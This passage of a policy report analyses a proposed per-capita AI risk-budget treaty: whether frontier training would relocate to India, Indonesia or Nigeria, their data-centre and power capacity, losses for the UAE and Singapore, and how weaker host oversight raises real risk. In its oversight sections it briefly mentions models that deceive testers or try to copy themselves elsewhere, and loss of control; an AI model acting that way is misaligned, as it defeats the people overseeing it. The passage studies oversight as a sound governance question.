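This exception favours the kind of relocation that a territory rule would encourage. An American cloud company can install chips in Indonesia without the new licence and let an American developer train there on Indonesia's risk share. An Indonesian company that wants to use the same share for its own model has to ask the US government for permission. A developer that moved its headquarters to Jakarta would lose the exception, so the exception makes it easier for an American company to move its computing abroad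 than its headquarters.

India and Nigeria aren't on the list of five countries, so the new country requirement doesn't affect them. That could change quickly if a president objected to frontier development moving there, since the government could add both to the list and narrow the exception for American companies. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) also threatens import restrictions and tighter chip controls against countries that tolerate evasion. Its *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says the new rule is meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around existing restrictions. The United States has therefore already used its control over chips to discourage a form of quota-hopping.

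### Caps that ignored population

The earlier AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration issued in January 2025, would have limited relocation much more. It sorted the world into three tiers. Close allies were in the top tier, and China, Russia and other countries under arms embargoes were in the bottom one. Most states were in the middle, including India, Indonesia, Nigeria, the UAE and Singapore.

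Each middle-tier country could import the equivalent of about 50,000 advanced chips through 2027 (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). The White House offered to double this cap for governments that aligned with the United States on export controls, clean energy and technology security (*Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). The formal quota was 790 million units of processing performance for every country, according to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*, so it did not depend on population.

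| State | People for each chip under the basic cap | Risk share (% of the budget) |
|---|---|---|
| India | about 29,500 | 17.8 |
| Indonesia | about 5,800 | 3.5 |
| Nigeria | about 4,800 | 2.9 |
| United Arab Emirates | about 230 | 0.14 |
| Singapore | about 120 | 0.07 |

Singapore's chip cap would have allowed about 250 times as many chips per person as India's, whereas a per-capita risk budget would give India a total share about 250 times Singapore's. If both systems had applied at once, India would have had plenty of unused risk share but too few chips to use much of it. For comparison, Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's Abilene site alone was running about 100,000 GB200 chips by December 2025.

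The rule left more room for companies that met its security standards. Clifford Chance's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) describes one kind of approval that let companies from top-tier countries put up to 7% of their worldwide AI capacity in a given middle-tier country. An American company with a million chips could have placed 70,000 in India. Approved companies from the middle tier could buy up to 320,000 chips over two years, and the Carnegie Endowment notes that these chips didn't count towards their country's cap. American companies also had to keep at least half of their computing power in the United States, according to Redwood Research. Under these limits, a developer could have done some training in India but could not have moved most of its computing there.

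The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, and the November 2026 rule formally removed most of it. Morrison Foerster lists the control on model weights among the parts removed. A future government that wanted to keep frontier development at home could still reuse the design of the country caps. Phillips-Robins and colleagues favour a more lasting version, perhaps negotiated with allies, that would steer chips towards democracies. India might do well under this version, since they count it among the democracies they want to work together.

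### If the United States has signed the treaty

Redwood assumes that blocking a company's departure keeps its work in the United States, but this might not be true under a binding risk budget. Once the American share has run out, another project can't lawfully run there, so a president who blocked its move to India would prevent it from running at all.

That weakens the political case for blocking the move. The United States would have to choose between losing the project and letting an American company run it in India on chips whose supply Washington controls. A government that cared mainly about American leadership would probably allow the move, but use export licences to set conditions on security and on who could copy the weights. It might still refuse if it feared that a foreign government would steal the model. Refusing would also be easier if the treaty held China back to a similar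 extent, because the United States would have less fear of falling behind.

The president's emergency powers might also be harder to use. They require an extraordinary foreign threat, and it would be awkward to describe a move that way when the president's own government had signed a treaty allowing it, although courts have read that condition broadly. The treaty could settle the question by forbidding states to block such moves or by requiring the home state's consent, much as the Atlantic tuna rules require a flag state to agree before its boat can fish on another state's quota. A consent rule would give Washington a veto over any American project's use of India's share.

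If the United States hasn't signed the treaty, its developers face no limit at home and have no reason to leave. Large-scale relocation therefore requires the United States to accept a treaty that gives it a far smaller risk share than its projects need. American negotiators would be unlikely to agree to that without something in return, and the right to buy other states' shares is an obvious demand. If they got it, most of the incentive to relocate would disappear.

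## India, Indonesia and Nigeria as hosts, and the loss to the UAE and Singapore

Even with a treaty in force and US consent, a developer would need somewhere to train its models. India is the only one of the three populous states that could plausibly host a frontier project within a few years, though its government has other priorities for AI. Indonesia might have enough capacity by about 2030. Nigeria is far from frontier scale and lacks the electricity to reach it soon. A small risk share would hurt the UAE more than Singapore, but both could keep much of their AI business by running models that are already trained.

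The largest AI data centres reached about 1 GW in early 2026, so one site of that size is a reasonable measure of frontier scale.

### Data-centre capacity

India had 1.57 GW of data-centre capacity in August 2026, up from about 375 MW in 2020, according to an official factsheet summarised in IANS's *India's data centre capacity likely to touch 8 GW by 2030* (2026). That exceeds the capacity of a single frontier site, but it includes every bank server and government database in the country. The consultancy Wood Mackenzie estimates that only 275 MW was dedicated to AI in 2025, according to IANS's *India Data Centre Capacity to Hit 12 GW by 2030* (2026).

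| | India | Indonesia | Nigeria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latest capacity | 1.57 GW | about 0.2 GW (2024) | about 0.05 GW |
| Official target or projection | about 8 GW by 2030 | about 2 GW by 2029 | 0.2 GW in five years |
| Latest capacity per person | 1.1 watts | 0.7 watts | 0.2 watts |
| Risk share (% of the budget) | 17.8 | 3.5 | 2.9 |

India would have to add about 1.5 GW a year to reach 8 GW by the end of 2030. The property firm CBRE expects it to add about a fifth of that in 2026, according to Prokerala's *India's likely to add 200 MW data centre capacity in H2* (2026). Another property firm, Knight Frank, counted 8.33 GW of planned capacity in June, but nearly two-thirds was at an early stage. Only another 0.32 GW was under construction, according to Prokerala's *India's data centre pipeline reaches 8.33 GW driven by AI adoption* (2026).

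The investment totals need similar caution. Rhodium Group's *Hyperscaler Heaven?*, an October 2026 report by an American research firm, puts the past year's commitments above $300 billion and forecasts that operating capacity will at least triple in three years. CBRE counts only about $173 billion since 2021 and links just over 15% of it to AI. The larger total probably includes many announced projects that may never be built.

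Some American developers are already coming to India. In June 2026 Meta agreed to lease a 168 MW AI data centre that the Indian conglomerate Reliance will build and run at Jamnagar, in Gujarat (Constantin 2026, *Meta strikes its first India data-centre deal with Reliance*). The site is about a sixth of frontier scale, with an option to expand. Meta chose it with no risk budget in place, so it wouldn't count as leakage.

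Indonesia had 0.74 watts of data-centre capacity per person in 2024 and aims for 6.87 watts in 2029, according to Antara News' *Indonesia to develop data center ecosystem through 2030* (2026). For 288 million people, that is an increase from roughly 210 MW to 2 GW. But the country needs at least 2.8 GW for basic computing, before any surge in AI, according to *Menakar Potensi Investasi Data Center di Indonesia* (Wandira and Ikhrawinata, 2026). A frontier developer would therefore compete with local users for capacity even if the government met its target.

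One Indonesian project comes fairly close to frontier scale. BDx, a Singaporean company, plans a 640 MW site in West Java and expects to open the first 120 MW in early 2027 (Tasyarani, 2026, *Singapore's BDx launches 640MW data center project in West Java*).

Nigeria's commercial data centres have 50 to 56 MW in operation (Anuforo, 2026, *AI revolution*). The country aims for 200 MW within five years (Whitehead, 2026, *Nigeria Targets 200MW of Data Centre Capacity*), and Lagos alone aims for more than 250 MW by 2030 (TechCabal, *Lagos wants to triple its data centre capacity by 2030*). At either target, all the data centres together would have about a quarter of the capacity of one frontier site.

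### Firm power

A training run needs electricity day and night. India generates plenty of cheap power but can't always deliver it. In the second quarter of 2026, according to Rhodium Group, India threw away over 8,100 gigawatt-hours of solar power, 11% of the total, because the grid couldn't carry it. That averages 3.7 GW, enough energy for about three frontier sites. But the surplus comes during the day and often in the wrong place, so a data centre would need other, probably more expensive, sources at night.

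Factories and data centres also don't benefit fully from cheap generation. Wholesale prices fell by 16% in 2025, but surcharges, transmission fees and inefficient distribution keep industrial prices high. Wood Mackenzie considers reliable power a bigger constraint than land.

Indonesia wants to put AI training centres in Kalimantan, Papua and other regions with potential for renewable energy. This makes sense for training, but more than 60% of the country's existing data centres are in Greater Jakarta and Batam (Setiawan 2026, *Deciphering Indonesia's data center dilemma*). A frontier site in Papua would have to start almost from nothing. The BDx site in West Java already has a large grid connection, so it could probably host a big project sooner.

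Nigeria's position is much worse. Its power plants have 13,625 MW of installed capacity, but in February 2026 only 4,384 MW was available on average, and the grid generated 4,102 MW, according to BusinessDay. Kasi Cloud (2026), a Nigerian data-centre company, aims to use no more than 1.6 watts in total for every watt its computers consume. At that efficiency, a site with 1 GW of computing would need 1.6 GW, or 39% of what the grid generated that month.

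The grid is also unstable. In August 2026 a partial collapse cut generation to 1,132 MW, less than one such site would need, according to allAfrica's *Discos Embark On Load Shedding As Power Grid Suffers Partial Collapse* (2026). A developer could generate its own electricity from gas, as Kasi Cloud partly plans to do. But gas plants already suffer supply disruptions, and data-centre operators' energy costs have risen by 64% since January.

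### Chips

US chip export controls affect India, Indonesia and Nigeria, although the newest country-specific licence requirement covers only Indonesia. The chips already in place differ widely between the three countries.

Rhodium Group describes India's computing capacity as severely underused by the country's own companies, even at subsidised rates. A frontier developer couldn't simply take over the spare capacity, however, because it is scattered among many buildings. Prokerala's *India's data center capacity surges to 1,789 MW in Jan-June* (2026) reports that nearly 15% of rental data-centre space was vacant. Even if that rate applied to all the capacity in India's seven main markets, only about 270 MW would be vacant, spread across 147 sites.

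The Australian start-up Firmus plans to build one of the region's largest data centres on Batam in partnership with Nvidia (Juwita, 2026, *Australian start-up Firmus to build Nvidia-powered data center on Batam*). Under the November chip rule, Firmus would apparently need a licence that an American company could avoid.

Nigeria has far fewer chips. Kasi Cloud's first building in Lagos, which uses Nvidia's older H100 and H200 chips, starts with 7.2 MW. The African technology company Cassava has bought 12,000 Nvidia chips for five sites on the continent and apparently set aside 3,000 for Cape Town, according to ITWeb Brainstorm. If the other four sites split the rest evenly, Nigeria would get about 2,250, compared with about 100,000 newer chips at OpenAI's Abilene site a year ago.

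The telecoms company Airtel is building a 38 MW site for AI in Lagos and has received its first chips, according to Techpoint Africa. The site should help Nigerian start-ups, but it doesn't bring the country close to training a frontier model.

### Researchers

Local researchers matter mainly if the attribution rule counts research as well as chips, or if the host wants more than rent.

India has the strongest base. Its software companies specialise in deploying AI for businesses around the world and have partnerships with large American technology firms, as Rhodium Group explains. But India's efforts to build frontier models from scratch have struggled, and Chinese models are now an attractive starting point. A developer would find many good engineers but relatively few people who have worked on a frontier training run.

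The official responsible for Indonesia's digital infrastructure strategy says the country has to develop staff and skills together with computing capacity, connectivity, cloud services and security. The government is also encouraging data-centre operators to work with universities. These are sensible steps for a country early in the process.

Nigeria's problem is partly a lack of equipment to practise on. About 95% of members of Zindi, an African data-science network, work on laptops without AI chips or use a Google cloud service, according to ITWeb Brainstorm. Daewoo took eight months to train its Bangladeshi recruits to make clothes, but learning to run frontier research would take much longer.

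### Government policy

India offers foreign data centres a 20-year tax holiday, and its states add concessions on land, power and duties. But a typical project still needs 30 to 40 approvals, according to Rhodium Group, and buying land is difficult. Developers therefore can't count on opening quickly, which is a serious weakness in an industry where delay costs so much.

The Indian government's Economic Survey for 2026 favours "frugal AI", meaning useful applications that need few resources, over frontier models that need a lot of computing, as Systemiq's *Scaling India's Data Centre Ecosystem* (2026) explains. This might make India more willing to let foreign developers use its risk share, because its own companies would have less need for it. But it could also mean that the government sees frontier projects as a poor use of scarce power.

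Indonesia's data-centre industry is fully open to foreign investors. The government plans to strengthen its policies in 2027, speed up development of data-centre zones in 2028 and meet its capacity target in 2029. A frontier site that opened before then would be ahead of the plan. Companies already complain of bottlenecks in importing equipment and delays in building infrastructure (Khalisha, 2026, *Indonesia's data center push gains ground, but faces execution test*).

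Nigerian policy is mainly about keeping Nigerian data in Nigeria. From January 2027 banks and payment companies will have to store records of domestic payments on local servers, which creates demand for storage and ordinary cloud services. But a US government agency is also paying for a feasibility study of two big AI data centres, according to Alwihda Info's *Intelligence artificielle au Nigeria* (2026).

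### Local resistance

Rhodium Group expects opposition in India to grow as long as the new data centres mainly serve customers abroad. State governments justified their concessions with promises of jobs that the industry can't create, in a country where unemployment is a sensitive issue. Disputes over land, water and electricity could add to the pressure. Rhodium considers the federal tax holiday fairly secure but thinks states may try to change the terms of their concessions.

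Meta's lease avoids some of these problems. The company will pay the full cost of its power and water, and the site will use desalinated seawater for cooling. Other developers could adopt the same terms, but this would not address the problem of jobs.

The Indonesian island of Batam has attracted at least 16 new data centres despite its limited supplies of clean water and electricity, according to Fadli (2026) in *Batam data center expansion threatens water, electricity supplies*.

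In Nigeria, even the chairman of the governing party has asked where the power for the 200 MW target will come from. About 90 million of the country's 242 million people have no electricity, as Jamiu (2026) reports in *Nigeria's $2B energy bailout tests President Tinubu reforms*. A government would struggle to defend letting a foreign AI company take more than a third of the grid's output. The recent suspension of a flagship data centre in Kenya exposed the gap between such plans and the grid's capacity, according to Africa Confidential's *Data centre boom hits power shortages* (2026).

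### What the UAE and Singapore would lose

The UAE is further along in its plans than any other state with a tiny risk share. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate UAE*, updated in November 2026, tracks the first gigawatt of the planned five-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi. OpenAI will use the site, and the Emirati company G42 will probably own the chips.

| Stage | Expected date | Computing power (H100-equivalents) | Total capital cost |
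|---|---|---|---|
| First two buildings, 200 MW | December 2026 | 253,000 | $7.6 billion |
| Full site, 1 GW | January 2028 | about 2 million | $37.9 billion |

The first two buildings alone would hold about 1.5% of the world's AI compute, based on Stanford HAI's total of 17.1 million H100-equivalents. If they did only frontier development and the budget matched today's risk, they would need about ten times the UAE's share. The world total has probably grown since then, but the UAE would still be far over its limit.

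The second date is much less certain than the first. Epoch AI based its timeline partly on a satellite image from November 2025, which showed two partly finished buildings and no clear sign of the other eight. That was before the war with Iran. On 1 March 2026 Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centres in the UAE, and debris damaged a third in Bahrain, according to RUSI's *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*.

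The UAE has since begun to revise its plans for the whole campus (The Straits Times, *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*, 2026). It intends to replace the single ten-square-mile campus with smaller, hardened sites, according to *The UAE is splitting up its $30bn AI data centre* (Stan, 2026). Electricity supply is also a constraint, because the full campus could use power equal to a quarter of the country's current demand (Zanon, *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet*, 2026).

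The UAE may still pursue its AI plans. Soliman (2026), in *The Impact of the Iran War on the Gulf's Grand AI Plans*, calls it misguided to treat the strikes as the end of the region's ambitions. But if war has already made the site riskier and slower to build, a developer would have a reason to look elsewhere besides the UAE's small risk share.

Singapore has less to lose, because much of its capacity serves banks, cloud customers and other ordinary users, which a risk budget wouldn't restrict. It also has little land or power to spare, so it was never likely to host many gigawatt training sites. Its capacity is nonetheless large for its population, at about 1.4 GW, or roughly 240 watts per person, more than 300 times the Indonesian figure. Singapore and neighbouring Malaysia are still expanding, according to *Southeast Asia's AI boom tests data center sustainability* (Harjani, 2026).

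### How small states could respond

Either state could try to buy shares. If each frontier project needs 5% of the budget, the UAE would have to buy 4.86 percentage points, which would cost $4.86 billion at the invented price of $1 billion a point. A single payment of that size would add about 13% to the cost of the gigawatt site. Annual payments would total more than the site's capital cost within eight years.

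The UAE could afford to pay something, but it would be bidding against the United States, which has a far larger shortfall. An American developer with a purchased share might also prefer to use it at home. The UAE would have to offer something else, such as quicker construction or cheap electricity, and the war has made that harder.

Running only finished models is the easiest option because it uses no risk share. OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UAE* suggests that the UAE site could serve users within 2,000 miles, up to half the world's population. Smaller, dispersed sites are better suited to serving customers than to a large training run, which works best with its chips close together. Singapore would also benefit from being near its customers.

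The drawback is that other governments would have to trust the host, because the same chips can train a model or run a finished one. Reinforcement learning also involves running a model many times to generate practice answers, so a site improving a model could look much like one serving customers. The UAE might therefore have to accept inspections that a state with a large unused risk share could avoid.

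Both states could also join with a larger one. Singapore would add only 0.07 points to Indonesia's 3.5, so its main contribution would be money and expertise, which BDx is already providing in West Java. The UAE could do the same in India, where one project would fit easily. Semafor's *The risk-off sentiment in Gulf data centers may be overblown* (2026) reports that after the strikes, investors and analysts predicted the UAE might have to look for sites abroad anyway.

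Partners that pooled their shares would have to agree on where to put the chips. If the UAE used India's share in Abu Dhabi, the arrangement would differ little from a sale, although India could ask for part-ownership or computing time instead of cash. If the chips went to India, the UAE would own part of a frontier site without hosting it.

### The case for hosting by population

A supporter of per-capita shares might want frontier development to move to India, Indonesia and Nigeria. The argument would go roughly like this:

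1. Everyone is exposed to the risk, so everyone has an equal claim to the benefits of allowing it.
2. States should therefore hold risk shares in proportion to their populations.
3. Frontier development should take place where those shares are.
4. The people who live there will then receive their fair part of the benefits.

A global catastrophe would reach Lagos as well as San Francisco, so equal exposure is hard to dispute. But equal exposure supports a claim to protection at least as strongly as a claim to profit. A Nigerian who gains nothing from frontier AI could reasonably ask for a smaller risk budget instead of a share in it.

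The comparison with climate policy is also weaker than it looks. Equal emission rights are attractive partly because everyone needs energy to cook, travel and keep warm. But people don't need training runs to take place in their own country, because about 20 projects can supply models to the whole world.

Dividing shares equally among people does not give them an equal chance to host a project. An Indonesian's share is as large as an Indian's, but Indonesia's population is too small for the country to host a 5% project unless it pools shares with another state. Governments would also hold the shares on behalf of their people, and could give most of the value to one province or one well-connected company.

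The argument is weakest where it moves from equal claims to equal hosting. If governments sold all the shares for $1 billion a point, the proceeds would come to about $12 per person worldwide, in India and Singapore alike. A sale would respect equal claims without moving any chips. Hosting would concentrate the benefits around a few sites, such as Jamnagar.

Population also doesn't measure a country's competence to host frontier AI development. Nigeria's risk share would be about 20 times the UAE's, but its current commercial capacity is about a twentieth of the gigawatt the UAE plans. A country can have a fair claim to part of the benefits and still lack reliable electricity or people who know how to secure a frontier model.

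### What residents would receive

Hosting a foreign project doesn't give residents control over it, and Liu and Turobov point out that their government may not control it either. In their data, Vietnamese firms are linked to only one position in the AI supply chain, although Vietnam hosts four.

Data centres offer few lasting jobs, though jobs are the benefit usually promised. Taxes could spread the benefits more widely, but India has given up much of this revenue through a tax holiday. The holiday is longer than the twelve-year working life that the Carnegie Endowment assumed in its model of data-centre costs, so a site could open and wear out before the holiday ended.

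Being close to the chips doesn't help local companies much either. Indian firms already leave subsidised computing capacity unused. The Core's opinion article *India's Data Centre Boom Leaves Startups And MSMEs Behind* (2026) argues that the boom mainly serves users of American services and that most Indian start-ups still rely on American tools and models. More foreign training runs wouldn't change this unless they came with training for local researchers or access to the models.

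The host countries would still see some gains. Construction brings temporary work, and a developer that pays for new power lines may leave the region with a better grid. India's software industry could benefit if frontier developers partnered closely with it. Indonesia wants its data centres to offer computing time to start-ups and small businesses, and could make this a condition of using its risk share. A large population doesn't guarantee any of these benefits, which depend on what the host demands.

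Residents of small states that planned early would also have a grievance. The UAE began clearing land for Stargate in 2025, when no risk budget existed, and a later rule would take away part of what it expected to gain. This is a good reason to give the UAE time to adjust, and perhaps compensation. It only weakly supports a permanently larger share, because the same reasoning would let the United States keep 72% of the budget for having built first.

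### Unused shares as bargaining power

The best defence of per-capita shares is that populous states could benefit without hosting anything. If the United States needs some of India's unused risk share, India can ask for something in return. Rhodium Group already expects India to demand reliable access to frontier models, stable tariffs and a major role in allied manufacturing in exchange for closer alignment with the United States. A large risk share would give India much more bargaining power. Access is a concern because the American order of June 2026 cut foreign users off from Anthropic's best models with almost no warning.

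Selling its share could help Nigeria even more, because it has so little chance of hosting. At $1 billion a point, one year's share would be worth $2.9 billion, more than the payment of just over $2 billion that its government approved in April 2026 to settle old debts to power companies. Nigerian businesses spend about $850 million a year on foreign cloud services, according to Kasi Cloud.

Nigeria could gain more leverage by working with its neighbours. It has proposed that African countries pool their computing resources for large-scale AI work that none of them could manage alone (Whitehead 2026, *Nigeria Proposes Pooling Africa's Compute for Large-Scale AI Work*). They could also pool their risk shares. Africa has nearly a fifth of the world's people, so together its states would have room for three 5% projects, as many as India. Pooling would also make it harder for buyers to play the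 states off against one another.

These states' bargaining power has limits. Their shares are worth little if the budget is large enough that nobody runs short, and the price would fall if many states tried to sell at once. India also depends on the United States for chips and models, so Washington can make threats in return. If governments banned sales, a state could profit from its share only by hosting, and Nigeria would have almost nothing to offer as a host.

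A state might also choose to leave its share unused. Fewer projects would then run, and the risk would fall for everyone, including the state's own people. India has more to gain from this than most countries, because more than a sixth of the people protected would be Indian.

For a state that does want to trade, one clear advantage of selling over hosting is that it can change its terms sooner. India could sell its share one year at a time and raise the price if demand grew, whereas it has already promised data-centre investors a 20-year tax holiday.

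## Whether oversight would be weaker and how much risk that adds

Frontier projects that moved to India, Indonesia or Nigeria would enter countries with no binding safety rules written for frontier developers. The drop in oversight would be smaller than this suggests, because American oversight is also weak and much of it would still apply to an American developer abroad. Part of the added risk would remain even under a strict government, because the projects would be filling risk shares that had gone unused.

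### Why location matters when the harm is global

Where a developer trains a model affects how likely a global catastrophe is, but not how many people are exposed to it. A thief can copy a model's weights more easily from a poorly guarded site, and a government without expert testers is less likely to notice a dangerous model in time.

Some causes of catastrophe don't depend on the site. A training method that produces a deceptive model in Texas will probably produce one in Gujarat as well. Let s be the fraction of a project's risk that depends on where it runs, and suppose the new site multiplies that part by m. The oversight factor k, the ratio of real risk abroad to real risk at home, is then

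k = 1 + s × (m − 1)

If a third of the risk depends on the site and the new site doubles that third, total risk rises by a factor of about 1.33. The new site would have to multiply that third by seven for the factor to reach 3. A factor of 3 is therefore hard to believe for a developer that only leases chips abroad. It is easier to believe if the headquarters and research staff move too, because a different government then has authority over the people who make the decisions.

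### Two calculations

Suppose the treaty's accounts record each project at the risk it would have in its home state, and call the total the booked risk. If a fraction f of the activity moves to hosts with an oversight factor of k, then

real risk = booked risk × (1 − f + f × k)

If 30% of activity moves and weaker oversight triples the risk of that activity, the real risk is 0.7 + 0.9, or 1.6 times the recorded figure. The accounts would show no change, because the same projects would be running in different places.

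The result is different if the moves use idle shares. Suppose 40% of the budget was idle, so real risk was 0.6 times the budget. If projects whose real risk is twice their booked risk then fill the idle part, they add 0.8 and bring real risk to 1.4 times the budget. Booked risk would exactly equal the budget, so every government would appear to be complying.

| Oversight factor | 30% of activity moves (real risk ÷ booked risk) | 40% of the budget was idle and fills up (real risk ÷ budget) |
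|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 0.6 rises to 1.0 |
| 1.33 | 1.1 | 0.6 rises to 1.13 |
| 2 | 1.3 | 0.6 rises to 1.4 |
| 3 | 1.6 | 0.6 rises to 1.8 |

At a factor of 1, filling the idle shares still raises real risk by two-thirds. Governments accepted that possibility when they set the ceiling, so filling the shares would not break the agreement. But the world would lose the margin of safety that the idle shares provided.

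The table also shows that weaker oversight adds more risk than the extra activity only when k is above 2. Filling an idle share adds its booked risk once through the activity and another (k − 1) times through weaker oversight. For example, if India filled idle share with three projects that each needed 5% of the budget, the activity would add 15 points, and a k of 1.33 would add another 5.

All these figures are relative to American oversight. If that oversight is so poor that a project in Texas carries twice the risk recorded for it, every number in the table doubles.

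### How strict the home states are

The United States has no federal law on frontier AI, and most of the legal duties currently come from states. As of 4 December 2026, Congress had three major proposals before it but had enacted none, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* by the news publication Transformer. Each would create a regulator that could block dangerous models.

*Toward a Federal Framework*, by the American think tank CSIS, is the most detailed comparison of these state rules and is current to June 2026. It covers six state laws and bills, the European Union's code of practice and two sets of voluntary commitments. Under all of them, a developer should write a safety framework, publish at least a summary of it, and assess and reduce its models' risks. The toughest American proposals have mostly failed. Legislators in California and New York considered requiring testing by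 outsiders but dropped the idea, although Illinois has kept it.

The state laws also cover few models. California and New York cover developers with at least $500 million in yearly revenue and models that took more than 10^26 operations to train. CSIS found that only three models on Epoch AI's list exceeded that compute threshold in May 2026. The EU's main threshold is a tenth as high and covers about fifteen more models. The EU's AI Office can also designate a smaller model it considers dangerous enough, which is useful now that developers can reach the frontier with less compute.

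| | Legal duties on frontier developers | Government testing | Security of weights | Deadline for reporting incidents | Power to stop a project |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | State laws only | By voluntary agreement | State laws and export controls | 24 hours to 15 days | No general power |
| European Union | Binding for models sold there | AI Office may test models | Binding duty | 2 to 15 days | Can order a model off the market |
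| India | Voluntary guidelines | Institute at an early stage | General cyber rules | 6 hours for cyber incidents | None written for AI training |
| Indonesia | Drafts | No public institute | Cybersecurity bill unfinished | 3 days for personal data breaches | None written for AI training |
| Nigeria | None specific to frontier AI | No public institute | General cybercrime law | 72 hours for cyber incidents | None written for AI training |
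| UAE | None specific to frontier AI | No public institute | Commitments to the United States | None specific to AI | None written for AI training |
| Singapore | Voluntary frameworks | AI Safety Institute | Cybersecurity Act | 2 hours for critical infrastructure | None written for AI training |

The table leaves out inspection because none of the seven sends inspectors to frontier training sites as a matter of routine.

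### Legal duties

India has so far chosen guidance over law. The *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2025), from the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY), set out principles and an action plan. Vikaspedia's *India AI Governance Guidelines*, a summary on an Indian public information site, explains that existing sector regulators keep the power to enforce. A company's liability would depend on its function, the level of risk and whether it had taken due care. This makes sense for a bank's chatbot, which a banking regulator already oversees, but no sector regulator is obviously responsible for a training run.

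The Indian government may be moving towards stricter rules. In July 2026 the ministry's top official said that existing laws had dealt with the early problems but that India might need a dedicated AI law (Kumar, *Govt weighs new AI law as evolving technology raises fresh concerns*, 2026). In October the minister promised a consultation paper within a month, which would be the foundation of a regulatory framework (Hindustan Times, *India to release AI regulation consultation paper within a month*, 2026). The paper is now late, which the ministry attributes to developments in advanced models (Hindustan Times, *MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed*, 2026). A frontier site in India would take several years to build, so the rules may differ from today's guidelines by the time it opens.

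Indonesia is further behind. In June 2026 its digital ministry submitted drafts of two presidential regulations, one on AI ethics and the other a national roadmap to 2029. They set broad principles and are meant to attract investment, according to Juwita's *Govt under pressure from US Big Tech as AI rules near launch* (2026). The deputy minister defended the roadmap's short horizon in Antara News' *AI Roadmap designed for 5-year period to track tech change* (2026), saying a ten-year policy might be too slow to change as AI advances. The government was still preparing both documents in October, according to Wicaksono's *Indonesia Siapkan Aturan Etika AI dan Peta Jalan Nasional* (2026).

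An Indonesian AI law is at an even earlier stage. In November, a parliamentary commission asked to put a bill on the 2027 agenda, and its deputy chair admitted the country had no AI law yet. The head of the legislation committee replied that the bill would have to wait for the medium-term list unless a preparatory study was ready (Putra (2026), in *Komisi I DPR Usulkan RUU Kecerdasan Artifisial Masuk Prolegnas 2027*).

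Nigeria has a national AI strategy, but its main relevant laws cover personal data and cybercrime. The UAE and Singapore also lack binding rules aimed at frontier developers, so a developer that moved from Abu Dhabi to India would lose little legal oversight.

An American developer that leased chips in India would keep most of its legal duties in the United States. The California and New York laws apply to the developer, so a company based in San Francisco would still have to publish its safety framework and report serious incidents. EU rules would also apply if it sold the model in Europe. The developer's American duties would weaken much more if the company itself moved abroad.

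### Testing and inspection

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation has agreements to test new models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release. The agreements are voluntary, and a June 2026 executive order kept them voluntary. A developer could send the centre a model trained in Jamnagar as easily as one trained in Texas, so moving the chips need not change this part of oversight.

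A host that wanted to run its own tests would need its own experts. India's Press Information Bureau lists an AI Safety Institute among the country's new institutions, along with a governance group and an expert committee. Under the guidelines, the institute gives technical advice and leaves enforcement to others. The October 2026 Hindustan Times opinion article *India must urgently get its own AI Safety Institute* argues that the country still needs a proper one, which suggests that the existing body does little frontier testing. Singapore's institute, the strongest among the five hosts, has led joint testing exercises with other governments, but it would have few frontier projects to test under per-capita shares.

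Inspection is weak everywhere, but a host government's ignorance matters more when the developer's home state is far away. In March 2025, Chinese engineers reportedly flew to Malaysia with hard drives full of data, used local servers with Nvidia chips to build AI models, and planned to take the models home. After the story came out in June, Malaysia's trade ministry said it was checking it, according to Fortune (2025). The government had apparently learned about the work from a newspaper, and a government can't judge the safety of a project it doesn't know about. The engineers may not have broken any Malaysian law, however, and American officials might know just as little about a particular training run in Texas.

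Employees who report dangers can partly make up for missing inspectors. California's law protects such employees at frontier developers, while New York removed similar protection from its law. California's law would probably not cover a technician in Gujarat who works for the data centre's Indian owner, even though that technician might be the first to see a security failure.

### Security of model weights

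Security is the part of oversight that depends most on the site. Every set of rules that CSIS compared, except Anthropic's own proposal for a law, asks developers to protect their model weights. But a policy written in California doesn't by itself secure a site in West Java, because the guards, local staff, network equipment and host country's spies all change when a project moves.

A developer has a strong reason to spend money on security, since stolen weights can help its competitors. But it may have less control over security than it is used to if it rents the building. A frontier project on the same terms as Meta's lease in Jamnagar would depend partly on an Indian company's security staff.

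Legal backing for security also varies. Singapore amended its Cybersecurity Act in 2024 to cover large data-centre and cloud providers. The UAE promised the United States in 2025 that it would align its security rules with American ones and prevent the diversion of American technology. Putra mentions that Indonesia's parliament is still working on its cybersecurity bill.

### Incidents and the power to stop

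India's deadline for reporting incidents is shorter on paper than California's. Since 2022, India's computer emergency team has required organisations to report cyber incidents, including attacks on AI systems, within six hours. California allows 15 days for most critical incidents and 24 hours when death or serious injury is imminent. The EU's deadlines run from two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for lesser harms.

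The Indian rule covers attacks on computers, though, so a developer might have nothing to report if its model deceived testers or tried to copy itself elsewhere. The Californian law comes closer to covering the danger that a risk budget is meant to limit, because its definition of catastrophic risk includes loss of control. In either country, officials would still need staff who could understand the reports.

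The power to stop a project is the weakest part of American oversight. A 2024 California bill would have required developers to be able to shut their models down completely. The governor vetoed it, and CSIS found no such requirement in the newer bills in California, Illinois, Michigan or New York. The European Commission can order a developer to restrict or withdraw a model, but that power applies to sales in Europe and does little to stop a training run in another country. The strongest American precedent for stopping a project is the June 2026 order against Anthropic's models, but it relied on export law, which was never designed for that purpose.

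Any host government, including those of India, Indonesia and Nigeria, can stop a training run by cutting off the electricity or sending in police. Knowing when to do so is harder, especially if the host earns rent from the project. Two governments would also be responsible for overseeing a leased site, and each might assume that the other was watching. Something like this seems to have happened with chartered tuna boats on the high seas.

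If an American developer moves only its chips, most of its legal duties and testing could stay the same. Site security and inspection would probably get worse, and emergency response would become more complicated. An oversight factor between 1 and 2 seems reasonable for a well-run project in India, though nobody has measured it.

### Bhopal

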